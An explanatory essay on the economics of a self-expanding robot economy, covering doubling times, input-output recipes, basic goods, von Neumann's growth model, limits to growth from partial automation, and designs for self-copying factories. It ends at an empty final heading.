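# Must a self-expanding robot economy scale every input, or only the scarce ones?

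## What does it mean for a robot economy to double?

A self-expanding robot economy is a hypothetical economy in which artificial intelligence and robots do all the work of building more robots and the factories, mines and power plants that robots depend on. Several writers call the rapid growth that would result an "industrial explosion". It has not begun. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing rather than for work.

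If robots become able to replace people in physical work, output could double repeatedly for as long as materials and energy allow. How long each doubling takes depends on what has to be built. A robot needs gearboxes, gearboxes need steel, steel needs electricity, and so on through most of heavy industry. Some people think only a few of these inputs would hold the expansion back, since the world already has plenty of the rest. Others think repeated doubling would soon use up that surplus.

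### Why capital does not compound today

A firm that does well can put its profits into a second factory, but it also needs a second set of workers, which factories cannot make. A single firm can hire them away from other firms, but a whole country cannot, so past a certain point more machines would stand idle. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives this as the reason Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and why most of their investment replaces worn-out equipment.

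In a robot economy, workers would be manufactured like other goods. Part of each year's output would go into new robots and new plants for them to run. This larger stock would produce more the following year, so growth would compound.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast a robot economy might expand, describes an array of machines in a set of factories that can copy itself only as a whole. Some of the machines make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and no single robot assembles a copy of itself.

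Binder supposes a robot that costs $30,000 and works around the clock at a job for which an employer would otherwise pay $30 an hour. It earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. But the number of robots couldn't necessarily double that fast, because the owner can spend the first robot's earnings on a second only if some factory has room to build it. The price of a robot today includes at most a kind of rent on that factory. Forethought corrects its own version of the calculation for this, because at large scale somebody has to build new factories, which costs much more than renting old ones.

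### Growth rates and doubling times

The doubling time is the time in which a quantity, here output or capital, doubles. A quantity that grows at a continuous rate *g* per year is e^(*gt*) times its starting size after *t* years. It reaches twice that size when *gt* equals the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, so

doubling time = 0.693 / *g*.

An economy growing at a continuous rate of 0.6 a year doubles in 1.16 years, or about fourteen months. Because new machines start adding to output at once, it grows by 82 per cent over a full year rather than 60. Estimates of the doubling time for a fully automated economy differ widely, but Binder's, of roughly one year, is a handy reference. US physical output now takes a few decades to double. An economy that doubled every year would be 32 times its original size after five years and 1,024 times after ten.

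### Recipes and the dependency graph

A robot, like any product, has a recipe, which is a fixed list of the inputs and equipment needed to make one unit. For example, a smelter uses up refined ore and roughly 15 megawatt-hours of electricity to make a tonne of aluminium, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the post that sets out Binder's method in full. The smelter is not used up, but doubling output requires a second one, so the list includes equipment too. The reasoning has to start with fixed recipes, even though firms can change them and probably would, since today's recipes suit human workers at human wages, as *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* argues.

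The closest thing to a recipe for every good in a country is an input-output table, which records what each industry buys from every other industry. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes one that distinguishes up to 402 industry groups, according to its *Guide to Interactive Industry Input-Output Accounts Tables*. Dividing what aircraft makers spend on aluminium by the value of the aircraft they produce gives one line of the aircraft recipe, in dollars of aluminium per dollar of aircraft. The BEA also publishes requirements tables, which add the inputs an industry needs indirectly, such as the electricity used to make the aluminium. All of these figures are averages over whole industries, so they can hide a shortage of one component. *Part 1* may have missed a shortage of computer chips for this reason, as its author conceded in a reply to readers.

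Joining up the recipes gives the dependency graph, a network that links each good to everything needed to make it, directly or through other goods. Robots require motors, motors require copper, copper requires mining trucks and electricity, trucks require steel, steel requires electricity, and electricity requires transformers and cables, which contain copper. The path soon returns to goods already on it. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, an interview with Cotra and Lee about when AI systems could sustain themselves, the journalist Clara Collier said it seemed very hard to her to separate the chips and energy that directly support AI from the rest of the economy, with its many thousands of component parts.

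The graph shows what needs what. It does not show what is scarce.

### When an input binds

Suppose a bakery has one oven, which bakes 40 loaves an hour, and can buy as much flour as it wants. A second oven would raise output to 80 loaves an hour, but another sack of flour wouldn't raise it at all. The oven is the binding input, meaning that its supply limits output now and only adding more of it would raise output. Extra flour is worth nothing to the baker at that moment, even though bread can't be made without flour.

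When supplies are limited, the binding input can change. UC San Diego's *Linear Programming Notes VII*, lecture notes on finding the best plan under several constraints, describe a furniture maker with 40,000 board feet of wood and 6,000 hours of skilled labour. The most profitable plan is to make about 1,333 finished chairs, at 30 board feet and four hours each, which uses all the wood and leaves some 670 hours of labour unused. One more board foot would add about $2.67 to profit, while one more hour of labour would add nothing. Economists call these values shadow prices. If the firm gets another 5,000 board feet, it uses up the spare hours, labour becomes the binding input, and further wood adds nothing to profit. So an input that does not bind today may still have to grow later.

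In a market, a firm that runs short of wood offers to pay more for it. How much more wood it gets depends on the supply elasticity, which is the percentage by which supply rises over a stated period when the price rises by one per cent. Macmillan's textbook chapter *The Elasticity of Supply* gives an example in which the price of cocoa rises by 10 per cent and growers supply 3 per cent more, so the elasticity is 0.3. The period matters because some goods take time to produce. Distillers cannot bring more ten-year-old whisky onto the market this year at any price.

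The size of the buyer also matters. The textbook's comparison of two industries that buy wood in the same market fits the dispute about robots fairly well. The toothpick industry could double with a negligible effect on the demand for wood, so toothpick makers can treat wood as unlimited. If house building doubled, the price of wood would rise, because new trees take years to grow.

### Robots, capital and output

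A claim that the robot economy doubles every year could be about robots, capital or the output of everything, and one of these can grow quickly while the others grow slowly.

The number of robots is the easiest quantity to double. Denain and Rivière find that yearly production of humanoids has been doubling every six months, but they warn against reading much into the trend, because going from a few hundred to a few thousand is far easier than going from 500,000 to a million. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that outside investors would invest heavily if the rate of return were high enough. The stock of robots could then grow faster than its own earnings would allow, until the market saturated. Until then, the rest of the economy would supply the inputs for the expansion, and might hardly be growing itself.

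The capital stock includes machine tools, smelters, buildings, power stations and transmission lines as well as robots. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, which models the transition from the present US economy to a fully automated one, puts US fixed assets at roughly $50 trillion. Most of that is in assets such as housing, shops and hospitals, which a fast-growing machine economy would need less of. A robot economy that supplies itself has to double the part of the stock that makes more machines, and robots bought from outside producers do not count toward that doubling.

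The output of the whole economy responds last. Suppose robot-run industries produce one per cent as much as everything else. If they double while the rest doesn't grow, total output rises by about one per cent. They need between six and seven doublings to match the rest.

It is also not obvious what to measure. Binder counts physical output rather than GDP, arguing that automation would make goods so cheap that a dollar total would be misleading. But tonnes of steel and kilowatt-hours can't be added together. In the *Part 2* model, machinery and metals double within months, because the US makes little of them now compared with what rapid growth demands. Utilities take about four years to double if plants run at their present intensity, while robots go from almost none to tens of millions. Binder settles on energy as the best single proxy for the size of the economy, since producing anything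 takes energy. That seems a reasonable measure and a demanding one, because energy is the slowest to scale of the sectors that matter most for growth.

Once every industry grows at the same rate, robots, capital and output all have the same doubling time. Until then, their doubling times can differ by years, so two people who quote very different figures may just be measuring different quantities.

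### The two positions

The narrow view is that a robot economy has to expand only the few inputs whose supply grows slowly. The best evidence for it comes from Denain and Rivière, who compared world production of each major robot component with the number that a robot needs and concluded that most components would not limit production. The world makes 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids a year would take less than 0.1 per cent of them. But present output of high-precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small motor lift a heavy limb, would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Making more robots than that would therefore require new reducer plants. Existing factories could also be redirected, since most US output now goes to consumers and the factories that serve them can turn to other work. By a rough estimate in *Once robots can do physical jobs*, converted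 car factories might produce a billion robots a year in under five years. On this view, the robot economy could for a good while buy most of its inputs from existing supply, and a planner who insisted on expanding everything at once would slow growth by spending money on inputs that were not limiting it.

On the broad view, the toothpick maker's position cannot last. An industry that uses a thousandth of the world's cameras will, after ten doublings, need 1,024 times as many, which is more than the world makes. The same eventually happens with every other input in finite supply, so on this view today's scarce inputs are just the first to run out. Even cheap, easily produced inputs have to scale. With unchanged recipes, a robot economy a thousand times larger needs a thousand times the copper wire and concrete, and therefore far more wire mills and cement works than exist. Existing car factories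 can be converted to make robots only once. Some inputs have little slack even at the outset. Electricity generation, for example, is already a large part of the economy and takes a lot of capital to expand. And because the dependency graph contains loops, expanding the supply of one input adds to the demand for others.

The two views are partly answers to different questions. Whether an input must ever grow depends on the recipes and the dependency graph, and if the recipes stay fixed, the mathematician John von Neumann's growth model can settle this exactly. When an input must start to grow depends on how much spare supply there is and how long new supply takes to arrive. Someone can accept that camera production must eventually rise and still think it absurd to build a camera factory in the first year. *Part 1* makes a similar distinction, in a reply to a reader who expected chips to be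 the bottleneck, between how fast things grow from what exists today and how fast they could grow in an economy already arranged for growth.

Construction also has to start before the shortage arrives. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a new factory takes two years or more in most Western countries. If the economy doubles every year, builders have to break ground when it is at most a quarter of the size at which it will need the factory.

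## Which inputs have to grow at all?

An input has to grow only if the growing industries need it themselves. If robot-run power stations double their output every year, the makers of cables and turbines have to keep up. Barbers use electricity, but power stations don't need haircuts, so the number of haircuts can stay the same.

The economist Piero Sraffa turned this into a definition in *Production of Commodities by Means of Commodities* (1960). A basic good is used, directly or indirectly, to make every good, including itself. All other goods are non-basic. Steel is basic because power stations contain steel and every industry uses power. Racehorses are non-basic, even though they are needed to breed more racehorses, because they aren't needed to make steel. Sraffa needed a more general definition for industries that make several goods at once, such as sheep farms, which produce both wool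 and mutton. *A Note on Basics, Non-Basics and Joint Production* traces that definition to section 60 of the book.

Sraffa's book deals with properties of an economy that stay the same whatever its scale, as Ronald Meek explained in *Mr. Sraffa's Rehabilitation of Classical Economics*, so it is not about growth. The distinction mattered to Sraffa because of prices. If steel becomes harder to make, costs change in every industry, but if racehorses become harder to breed, only the people who buy them are affected.

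Suppose every car needs at least a tonne of steel. If car production grew by 60 per cent a year for ever and steel production by 30 per cent, there would eventually be less than a tonne per car, however plentiful steel was at the start. In the long run, no input can grow more slowly than the goods made from it. Basic goods all go into one another, so on a path of sustained growth they must all grow at the same rate. A non-basic good needs basic goods, so it cannot outgrow them for ever, but it can grow more slowly, stay constant or disappear.

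### A toy economy

A simple example is an economy that makes only machines and energy. Making a machine uses up 0.2 units of energy, and making a unit of energy uses up 0.1 units. The machine industry also needs one machine as equipment for each machine it makes per year, and the energy industry needs three for each unit of energy it makes per year. Nothing wears out, and the owners put every new machine to work.

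Let *m* be the yearly output of machines and *e* the yearly output of energy. The energy industry has to supply both industries, so

*e* = 0.2*m* + 0.1*e*, which gives *e* = 0.222*m*.

The stock of machines in use is then

*m* + 3*e* = 1.667*m*.

Each year the economy adds *m* machines to a stock of 1.667*m*, so it grows at a rate of 1/1.667, or 0.6 a year.

If the economy starts with 100 machines, 60 of them make machines and 40 make energy. The 40 produce 13.3 units of energy a year. The machine industry uses 12 of these and energy production uses the other 1.3. The 60 produce new machines at a rate of 60 a year, and the owners have to send 24 of every 60 to the energy industry to keep the same split.

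If they instead send all 60 to the machine industry because they want more machines, that industry will have 120 machines but still only enough energy to make 60 a year, so half of its machines will be idle. The stock of machines will keep growing by 60 a year, but output will never rise.

If energy came free from outside, the economy would need no energy industry. The machine stock would equal yearly machine output, and the economy would grow at a rate of 1.0 a year, doubling in about eight months instead of fourteen. A robot economy gains in the same way from any input it can buy without expanding the supply, for as long as the outside supply lasts.

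Adding barbers to this example economy does not change its fastest possible growth rate, which is still 0.6. Suppose a haircut uses up 0.1 units of energy and a yearly output of one haircut ties up half a machine. Neither the machine industry nor the energy industry uses haircuts, so the economy can reach that rate without producing any.

The barbers can also stay open. Twelve haircuts a year take six machines in salons and four in the energy industry to supply the salons. The other 90 of the original 100 machines and their successors still grow at 0.6 a year. This diverts ten machines only once, and after a few doublings they are a small share of the total.

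Haircuts slow growth only if their number has to rise along with everything else. If customers insisted on one more haircut for every additional machine made per year, each unit of machine output would tie up 2.5 machines rather than 1.667, and growth would fall to 0.4. The number of haircuts would then have to grow only because customers insisted on it, since neither industry needs them.

### Von Neumann's growth model

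The toy economy has one recipe for each good, and each recipe makes only one good. John von Neumann solved the problem for any number of goods and any number of ways of making them. He presented the solution at a Princeton seminar in 1932, and it appeared in English as *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945). In the model, each process uses fixed amounts of some goods and produces fixed amounts of goods one period later. Equipment is both an input and an output, so a lathe goes in and a slightly older lathe, which counts as a different good, comes out.

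For any plan, one can divide the amount of each good that the economy turns out in a period by the amount that it took in. The good with the lowest ratio sets the pace, since the economy cannot repeat the plan on a larger scale than that good allows. The best plan is the one that makes the lowest ratio as high as possible. In symbols, if process *i* runs at intensity *x*ᵢ, takes in *a*ᵢⱼ of good *j* and turns out *b*ᵢⱼ, the growth factor is

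α = max over *x* of min over *j* of (Σᵢ *b*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ) / (Σᵢ *a*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ).

A growth factor α of 1.6 means growth of 60 per cent per period. Von Neumann proved that a solution always exists and that α has only one value, even when several plans achieve it.

Some goods may have a higher ratio than α under the best plan. The economy produces more of them than it can use, and the surplus grows along with everything else. Von Neumann showed that such a good has a price of zero. Suppose the energy industry gives off ten units of warm water with every unit of energy, and making a machine takes one unit of warm water. There are then 2.2 units of warm water for every machine, every year. An owner who tried to charge for warm water would lose the buyer to someone with a surplus. Industries need more warm water each year, but nobody has to build anything to get it. As Champernowne noted in *A Note on J.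 von Neumann's Article*, the solution determines which goods are free, so nobody has to decide that beforehand.

Warm water stays in surplus because its supply grows with the economy. The world's current surplus of cameras or cement does not grow this way, so cameras and cement are not free goods in von Neumann's sense. Neither are most of the other inputs that the narrow view counts as abundant.

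The model also gives prices for goods that are not free. It makes the interest rate equal to the growth rate, so in the toy economy a unit of energy costs as much as two machines. Producing that unit ties up three machines, on which interest at 0.6 comes to 1.8 machines, and the energy used up costs the other 0.2. A haircut would cost half a machine. If barbers used twice as much equipment, the price of a haircut would rise but the prices of energy and machines would not change, which is Sraffa's point about non-basic goods.

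Von Neumann made some strong assumptions: that doubling the inputs always doubles the output, that people reinvest all income beyond the necessities of life, and that the supply of labour and natural resources can expand without limit. Full automation comes closer to meeting the assumption about labour than any economy of the 1930s did, but the assumption about natural resources is no more realistic than it was then.

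He also assumed that every process uses or produces at least a tiny amount of every good. Otherwise the economy could split into unconnected parts that grow at different rates, like two islands that never trade. But real power stations neither use nor produce haircuts, so anyone who applies the model to a real economy has to decide which goods to include.

### The general form

The calculation for the toy economy works in the same way for hundreds of industries, with tables of numbers in place of single numbers. If the economy reinvests everything, the output of each good has three uses: other industries use some of it up, some replaces equipment that has worn out, and the rest becomes new equipment. So

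*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*.

Here *x* is the list of yearly outputs. Table *A* gives the amount of each good that each industry uses up per unit of output, *D* the amount it needs for replacing equipment, and *B* the amount it ties up as equipment. The growth rate is *g*. Rearranging gives

(*I* − *A* − *D*)⁻¹*Bx* = (1/*g*)*x*,

where *I* is the identity matrix, the table that leaves any list unchanged. Each column of the table on the left shows everything that the economy must produce, counting indirect requirements, to install the capacity for one more unit a year of some good. In the toy economy, capacity for one more machine a year takes one machine and 0.22 units of energy. Capacity for one more unit of energy takes three machines and 0.67 units of energy.

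Multiplying a list of outputs by the table usually changes the list's proportions. A list that keeps its proportions is an eigenvector of the table, and the factor by which it is scaled is the eigenvalue. In the toy economy, the eigenvector is one machine to 0.222 units of energy. The eigenvalue is 1.667, the number of years needed to reproduce the whole stock of machines at the current rate of output. One divided by the eigenvalue is the growth rate, 0.6. The Perron–Frobenius theorem shows that if every good goes into every other, exactly one mix of outputs can keep growing in fixed proportions, and that mix contains a positive amount of every good.

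The equation gives the fastest growth only if the table leaves out slow-growing goods that the other goods can grow without. Suppose that ten racehorses produce one foal a year, so the stock of racehorses can grow at a rate of at most 0.1 a year. If the table includes racehorses, all the goods can grow in step at a rate of at most 0.1, although machines and energy could grow at 0.6 without them.

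### What the fastest-growing economy consists of

Binder solved this equation for the United States in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, using 398 industries from the 2017 input-output tables and official figures on the equipment and buildings each industry owns. Binder set household consumption and exports to zero and added two industries, for robot bodies and computing. Every industry has to buy from these two in proportion to the wages it pays today. The resulting economy doubles about once a year, and its make-up is very different from today's.

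| Industry | Growth in share | Share in the fastest-growing economy | Share of US output now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | 16-fold | 17.1% | 1.1% |
| Primary metals | 11-fold | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| Fabricated metals | 6.4-fold | 6.4% | 1.0% |
| Electronics | 5.8-fold | 6.4% | 1.1% |
| Construction | 4.1-fold | 19.5% | 4.7% |
| Motor vehicles | 3.4-fold | 6.2% | 1.8% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% | – |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% | – |

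The six existing industries in the table rise from about a tenth of output to more than three-fifths. Robots account for only 1.4 per cent, so a robot economy growing at full speed would mostly put up buildings and make machinery and metal. Binder warns against taking the shares too literally, because they use today's prices, which would change a great deal.

Once the economy has reached this mix, every industry that the core depends on has to grow at the same rate, however small its share. Robot production has to grow as fast as construction, and so does the production of bearings and industrial gases. This is the most favourable result in the theory for the broad view. Supporters of the narrow view can reply that it describes an economy that has already reached the right mix, while today's economy has far too little machinery and far too much of many other things.

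Production of consumer goods does not have to grow, because no industry needs them as inputs. Making a family's sofa takes wood, steel and electricity, but the growing industries do not use sofas to make anything.

### Inputs that exist only for human workers

Whether a good is basic depends on who does the work. Von Neumann counted workers' food and other necessities as inputs to production, which is reasonable when the workers are human. Steelworkers have to eat, so making steel requires bread, and since nearly everything requires steel, bread is basic. If robots replace the steelworkers, bread is no longer basic, but gearboxes become basic because the robots need them.

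The official tables describe an economy of human workers. When a mining company buys lunch for its miners, for example, the tables count the lunch as an input to ore. Binder's first calculation therefore includes lunches for miners and offices for managers among the inputs the robot economy must produce, even though that economy has no human miners or managers.

In a later instalment, Binder went through the tables row by row to remove inputs that a robot economy would not need. Binder removes office buildings, shops and hotels entirely but keeps warehouses. Lorries and other vehicles are cut by 10 per cent to account for the driver's cab, and factory buildings by 10 per cent for bathrooms, locker rooms and car parks. Services are harder to sort, because a firm without employees needs no payroll department or advice on employment law but still needs audits and somebody or something to decide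 where to invest. Binder assumes that part of what firms now spend on lawyers, accountants and consultants would disappear, and admits that the fraction is a crude guess. Removing offices saves the most, and growth is faster with all these cuts.

The clean-up probably doesn't go far enough to show which goods are really basic, because an input-output table records what firms bought, not which purchases they needed. In *Part 1*, the recipe for computing comes from the accounts of firms that process and host data. Those firms buy advertising, so advertising counts as something that a self-expanding robot economy needs for its data centres. The table's 398 industries are also too few to show which of the thousands of products within each one are necessary. The calculation is good evidence that heavy industry has to grow and consumer industry does not, but it is weak evidence about any particular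 good and can't be read as a list of things to build.

### Does automating part of the economy have a ceiling?

A common argument implies a much lower limit on growth. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025), a blog post by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, makes a version of this argument using a model by the economist Benjamin Jones. If an industry makes up a share *X* of the economy, automating it completely can multiply total output by at most 1/(1 − *X*). Software is about 2 per cent of the economy, so even unlimited free software would add only about 2 per cent to output. Barak puts cognitive work at 30 per cent or more of the economy, and automating a 30 per cent share would add a little over 40 per cent. He calls these calculations rough and says the gain could be larger if AI also made other industries more productive, for example through new discoveries.

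The formula is correct if every unit of output needs each kind of work in a fixed amount. Let a share ρ of the work stay with people while machines do the rest λ times as fast as people did. The time needed for one unit of output falls from 1 to ρ + (1 − ρ)/λ, so output per hour rises by a factor of

1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/λ).

This never exceeds 1/ρ, or 1/(1 − *X*), however fast the machines become. Computer scientists call the result Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a program can run when a programmer speeds up only part of it.

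The barber example shows what this assumes about an economy. Suppose that 70 of every 100 workers make machines and energy, the other 30 cut hair, and robots then take over everything except haircuts. The 70 can retrain as barbers, so the number of haircuts can rise from 30 to 100, or to 3.3 times its old level, which is 1/(1 − 0.7). If machines and haircuts had to stay in the same proportion, machine output and the economy as a whole would also have to stop growing at 3.3 times their old levels.

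But the machine industry doesn't use haircuts, so it can keep doubling while the same 30 barbers cut the same amount of hair. Valued at the original prices, total output is 5.9 times its starting level after the machine industry has doubled three times, already above the formula's ceiling of 3.3, and about 717 times after ten doublings. The formula gave 3.3 because it treats total output as a fixed bundle in which every sector has to grow in proportion. This repeats the racehorse mistake of assuming that the slowest-growing good limits industries that don't need it.

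The ceiling on growth is real when a basic good still requires human work. If the law required a human inspector at every power station, and one worker in a hundred were an inspector, the economy could grow up to a hundredfold as everybody else retrained as inspectors. It would then stop growing, however many robots it had. In the example with the barbers, there was no such limit, even though robots had taken over only 70 per cent of the work. So how far the economy can grow depends on whether the robots' own industries need anything that robots can't provide, more than on the share of the economy that robots can run.

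Economists who expect slow growth from AI often assume that every input has to grow. In the model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), every task is essential and total output can never exceed the output of the scarcest task. If automation continues at its historical pace, yearly growth in the model reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. The assumption is plausible within a single industry, since a car factory can't sell more cars than it can fit with brakes even if it automates everything else, but it is less plausible for the whole economy, where a shortage of hairdressers doesn't stop a steel mill. Even in this model, growth explodes once every essential task has been automated, and a robot economy as defined here starts with at least the tasks needed for its own expansion already automated.

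The fixed bundle is easier to defend if output means what people want rather than what factories make. Somebody with a thousand times as many machines but the same number of haircuts, teachers and nurses is not a thousand times better off. Machines would also become very cheap compared with haircuts, so total output would rise much less when valued at the new prices than at the old ones. Something like the 1/(1 − *X*) limit may therefore hold for longer for GDP or living standards, but it does not limit how fast the physical stock of machines and power stations can double.

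### Work that growth needs and work it does not

The economist Pascual Restrepo similarly distinguishes between kinds of work in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He imagines an economy in which computers can do any job with enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing. He calls a type of work a bottleneck if output cannot grow without limit unless that work also grows without limit or an extra unit of it becomes infinitely valuable. Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both the amount of the work and the value of an extra unit stay bounded.

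The condition about value also covers cases that fixed recipes leave out. Suppose output equals the square root of energy multiplied by inspections, so that more energy can partly make up for a lack of inspections. If the number of inspections is fixed and energy grows at 0.6 a year, output still grows at 0.3 a year, whereas with a fixed recipe it would stop growing. But the value of one more inspection rises every year without limit, so inspection is a bottleneck on Restrepo's definition.

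For bottlenecks, Restrepo reaches the same conclusion as the theory of basic goods. If computers did some of the bottleneck work and people did the rest, only the computers' part would expand. To keep growing, an economy has to expand all its bottleneck work at the same rate, so computers eventually do some of every kind. Supplementary work may stay with people for good, but its wages can't rise indefinitely, because at some point a computer would be cheaper.

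Restrepo's examples of bottlenecks include producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, logistics, science, national defence, and feeding and sheltering people. The supplementary examples include literature, hospitality, design, customer support, judicial work and perhaps academic economics. These are only illustrations, and they don't carry over directly to robots. "Output" in this model includes whatever people value, so feeding people is essential by almost any standard. A group of industries that only builds machines for its own use needs no food, but it might well need design.

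Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in their *Discussion* of Restrepo's work, point out that if tasks can replace one another easily enough, an economy could grow without limit by expanding just one of them. More generally, automating a set of tasks that can sustain growth by itself would be enough, and the other tasks could be automated later or never.

Thompson and colleagues also make the opposite objection, that replacing human labour is not enough if growth also depends on things labour can't make, such as rare earth minerals. Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, just as von Neumann did with an unlimited supply of natural resources. A model of a robot economy can't assume either, because the economy has to build its own chip factories and dig its own ore.

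## Could a small set of industries be split off and copy itself?

The theory of basic goods identifies a self-reproducing core, the set of industries that need one another's products to expand, but it doesn't give the core's size. If a few hundred machines on one site could make everything they consist of, a robot economy could start small and leave the rest of the world's industry as it is. It couldn't start small if the core includes most of heavy industry.

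People who think a small set of industries could copy itself start with mining and manufacturing. If a company automated both, its mines could supply its smelters, the smelters could supply its machine shops, and the shops could build more mining equipment, smelters and machine tools. Robots need no doctors or schools, so the company could expand without growth in those services. It would still have to buy computer chips and perhaps rare earths from the rest of the economy, but only a little of either for each tonne of new machinery. Its growth would then depend on raw materials and on how fast its machines run.

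Sceptics reply that industries are too closely tied together for this. Nearly every product is within about three steps of steel, concrete and copper wire, because it contains them, is made with equipment that contains them, or is made with equipment whose own manufacture required such equipment. A self-sufficient company in the Australian outback would have to make almost all of these staples itself, at close to world prices. It would then be as large as the economy of a big country and contain most kinds of industry. Any industry in it that couldn't grow would hold back the rest, much as the 1/(1 − *X*) formula implies.

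Supporters answer that the core would be very large but far smaller than today's economy, and smaller even than today's manufacturing sector, which mostly serves consumers. They accept that the formula holds at first, but expect it to fail once enough supply chains produce their own inputs. The sceptics' argument also gets some dependencies backwards, since hotels need steel but steel mills don't need hotels. Sceptics can grant this and still say that the core would be as big as a large country's economy, even without things like wine and art.

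Neither side has shown its main claim. Supporters have no parts list for the core, so they can't know that it would buy only a little from outside. Sceptics haven't counted the steps that matter, from steel back to everything steelmakers need. They also confuse the variety of products a core needs with the quantity. A core might need ten thousand kinds of product but only a few kilograms of each. Binder's calculation for the United States groups industries too broadly to settle the question.

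### Designs for a self-copying factory

Some engineers have tried to list the parts that such a system would need. They use "closure" to mean the share of its own parts that a system can make, and some call the imported parts "vitamins", because the human body also needs small amounts of substances it can't make.

In the summer of 1980 a NASA study group designed a factory that would land on the Moon and build copies of itself from lunar soil (Freitas and Gilbreath 1982, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, section *Feasibility*). Mining robots dig soil, and chemical plants separate it into elements. Other machines cast and cut parts, robots assemble them, and a canopy of solar cells provides power. The first factory, or seed, weighs 100 tonnes and makes 100 tonnes of its own components in a working year.

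The group chose both figures beforehand. A hundred tonnes was roughly what four Apollo missions could have carried, and one year seemed a reasonable copying time. Its estimates for the separate subsystems added up to between 63 and 146 tonnes, which is consistent with the target but only a weak test of it. In its growth table, the group counts two calendar years for every working year, presumably because of the long lunar night.

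*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) starts with a 7.7-tonne set of machines that can't copy itself. It makes a cruder set, which has to be 2.5 times as heavy to do the same work because the first alloys are poor, and later generations improve on that. Earth supplies robots and complete electronics at first, then only the chips, and nothing by the sixth generation. Each generation takes two years, assuming 3D printers at least four times as fast as those on sale at the time. At the old speeds, a generation could take ten years.

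The smallest design is for use on Earth. *It’s time for a self-reproducing machine* (Feynman, 2024) describes the Autofac, a metal shed one metre across that weighs 50 kilograms and contains robot arms and miniature machine tools. Its owner feeds in a 60-kilogram package of steel castings, electronics and other parts, and the Autofac turns them into a second Autofac. Feynman estimates that this takes five weeks.

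*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) sets out the theoretical requirements that any such design must meet, but does not propose a factory design.

| Source | Closure | Imported parts | Copying time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA study group | 100% as the goal; 90–95% may be cheaper | Microelectronics, ball bearings, precision instruments | One working year |
| Freitas and Merkle | 90–96%, from earlier studies | The same | None given for a factory |
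| Metzger and colleagues | Electronics reach 90%, 95%, 99% and then 100% in the last four generations | Robots and electronics, later only chips | Two years per generation |
| Feynman | 92% by mass, once the machines have a steel mill | Lubricant, electronics, copper wire, abrasives | Five weeks |

The range of 90 to 96 per cent has a weak basis. It comes from studies around 1980 of space factories that nobody had built and that would make products such as solar cells, not copies of themselves.

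### Closure by mass, by number and by information

Closure by mass is the easiest kind to calculate. If 4 tonnes of a 100-tonne factory come from outside, its closure is 96 per cent. Mass is a sensible measure for a lunar factory because freight is expensive. Metzger and colleagues assume that putting a kilogram into low Earth orbit costs about $10,000, and that each kilogram landed on the Moon requires launching four.

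On Earth, measuring by mass makes a factory look more independent than it is. Feynman's 92 per cent comes from the proportions in which the US economy uses materials, and most of it is steel. A reader of his post objected that steel is cheap because it is easy to work, and that the sale value of the parts, or the number of people who make them, would be a better measure. Suppose a machine contains 98 kilograms of steel worth $1,000 and two kilograms of motors, bearings and chips worth $4,000. An owner who can make only the steel parts can make 98 per cent of the machine by mass but only 20 per cent by value. Feynman agreed that the imported parts are worth far more per kilogram.

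Counting the kinds of part gives a different answer again. A factory that can make 9,999 of its 10,000 kinds of part has 99.99 per cent closure by this measure, but it can't finish a copy without the last one. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a later engineering paper, adds that the factory must also make all the tools used to make those parts.

The tools have parts of their own, so the list grows. If the first 1,000 kinds of part require tools with 500 new kinds, those require tools with another 250, and so on, the list ends at 2,000. If every 1,000 kinds always required another 1,000, it would never end. The NASA group's rule in *Feasibility* is that each part must, on average, add less than one new part. The group expected the list to end because machines share so many shafts, motors and wires. But it had no figure for the list's length, and wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient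 machine economy "remains unknown".

Freitas and Merkle point out that the factories of the United States as a whole can make more factories, so full closure must be possible. This argument is sound for a system the size of a country. Their smaller example is Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which took in ore, coal and rubber from Ford's own mines and plantations and made nearly every part of a car. But making the parts of a car doesn't require making blast furnaces, so a plant can come close to full closure for its product without being able to reproduce itself.

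Feynman's view is close to the sceptics': he thinks the smallest technological system that can copy itself unaided is the whole economy. One of his readers replied that an economy could still copy itself without pianos, piano makers or piano teachers, or with five models of car instead of a thousand. A core set of industries could also manage with fewer alloys and four standard sizes of screw.

Another reader argued that some of these savings would make the core less efficient than the economy around it, since manufacturers use plastics and carbide cutting tools because they are cheaper overall, and the core would go back to steel. Feynman accepts some inefficiency as long as the machines produce more value than they use up, because he wants the shortest copying time. That is a fair answer for a design that imports the difficult parts, but it is harder to defend for a core that has to make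 everything.

The choice of materials matters just as much. The NASA group calculated how much lunar soil would have to be processed to obtain every element in a factory. A factory that used the same 84 elements as US industry would take almost 3,000 tonnes of soil per tonne of factory, while the group's own lunar design, which used 18 elements, would take 45. In every case, the first 90 per cent of each tonne took between 2 and 14 tonnes of soil, and the rest took from ten to a thousand times more. The group concluded that importing the last 5 or 10 per cent might be cheaper.

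A factory also needs instructions and control, a requirement the group called information closure. The group considered running the lunar factory from Earth. Freitas and Merkle count a system as self-replicating if it makes all of its own structure, whoever controls it. That works as a definition, but outside control is still an imported input and can run short like any other. The Autofac depends on a distant data centre and asks a person for help when it gets stuck. As the machines multiply, each can get less human help. Feynman says the scheme will fail unless the number of hard problems per machine falls faster than the number of machines rises, and he admits he can't prove it will.

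### The arithmetic of imported parts

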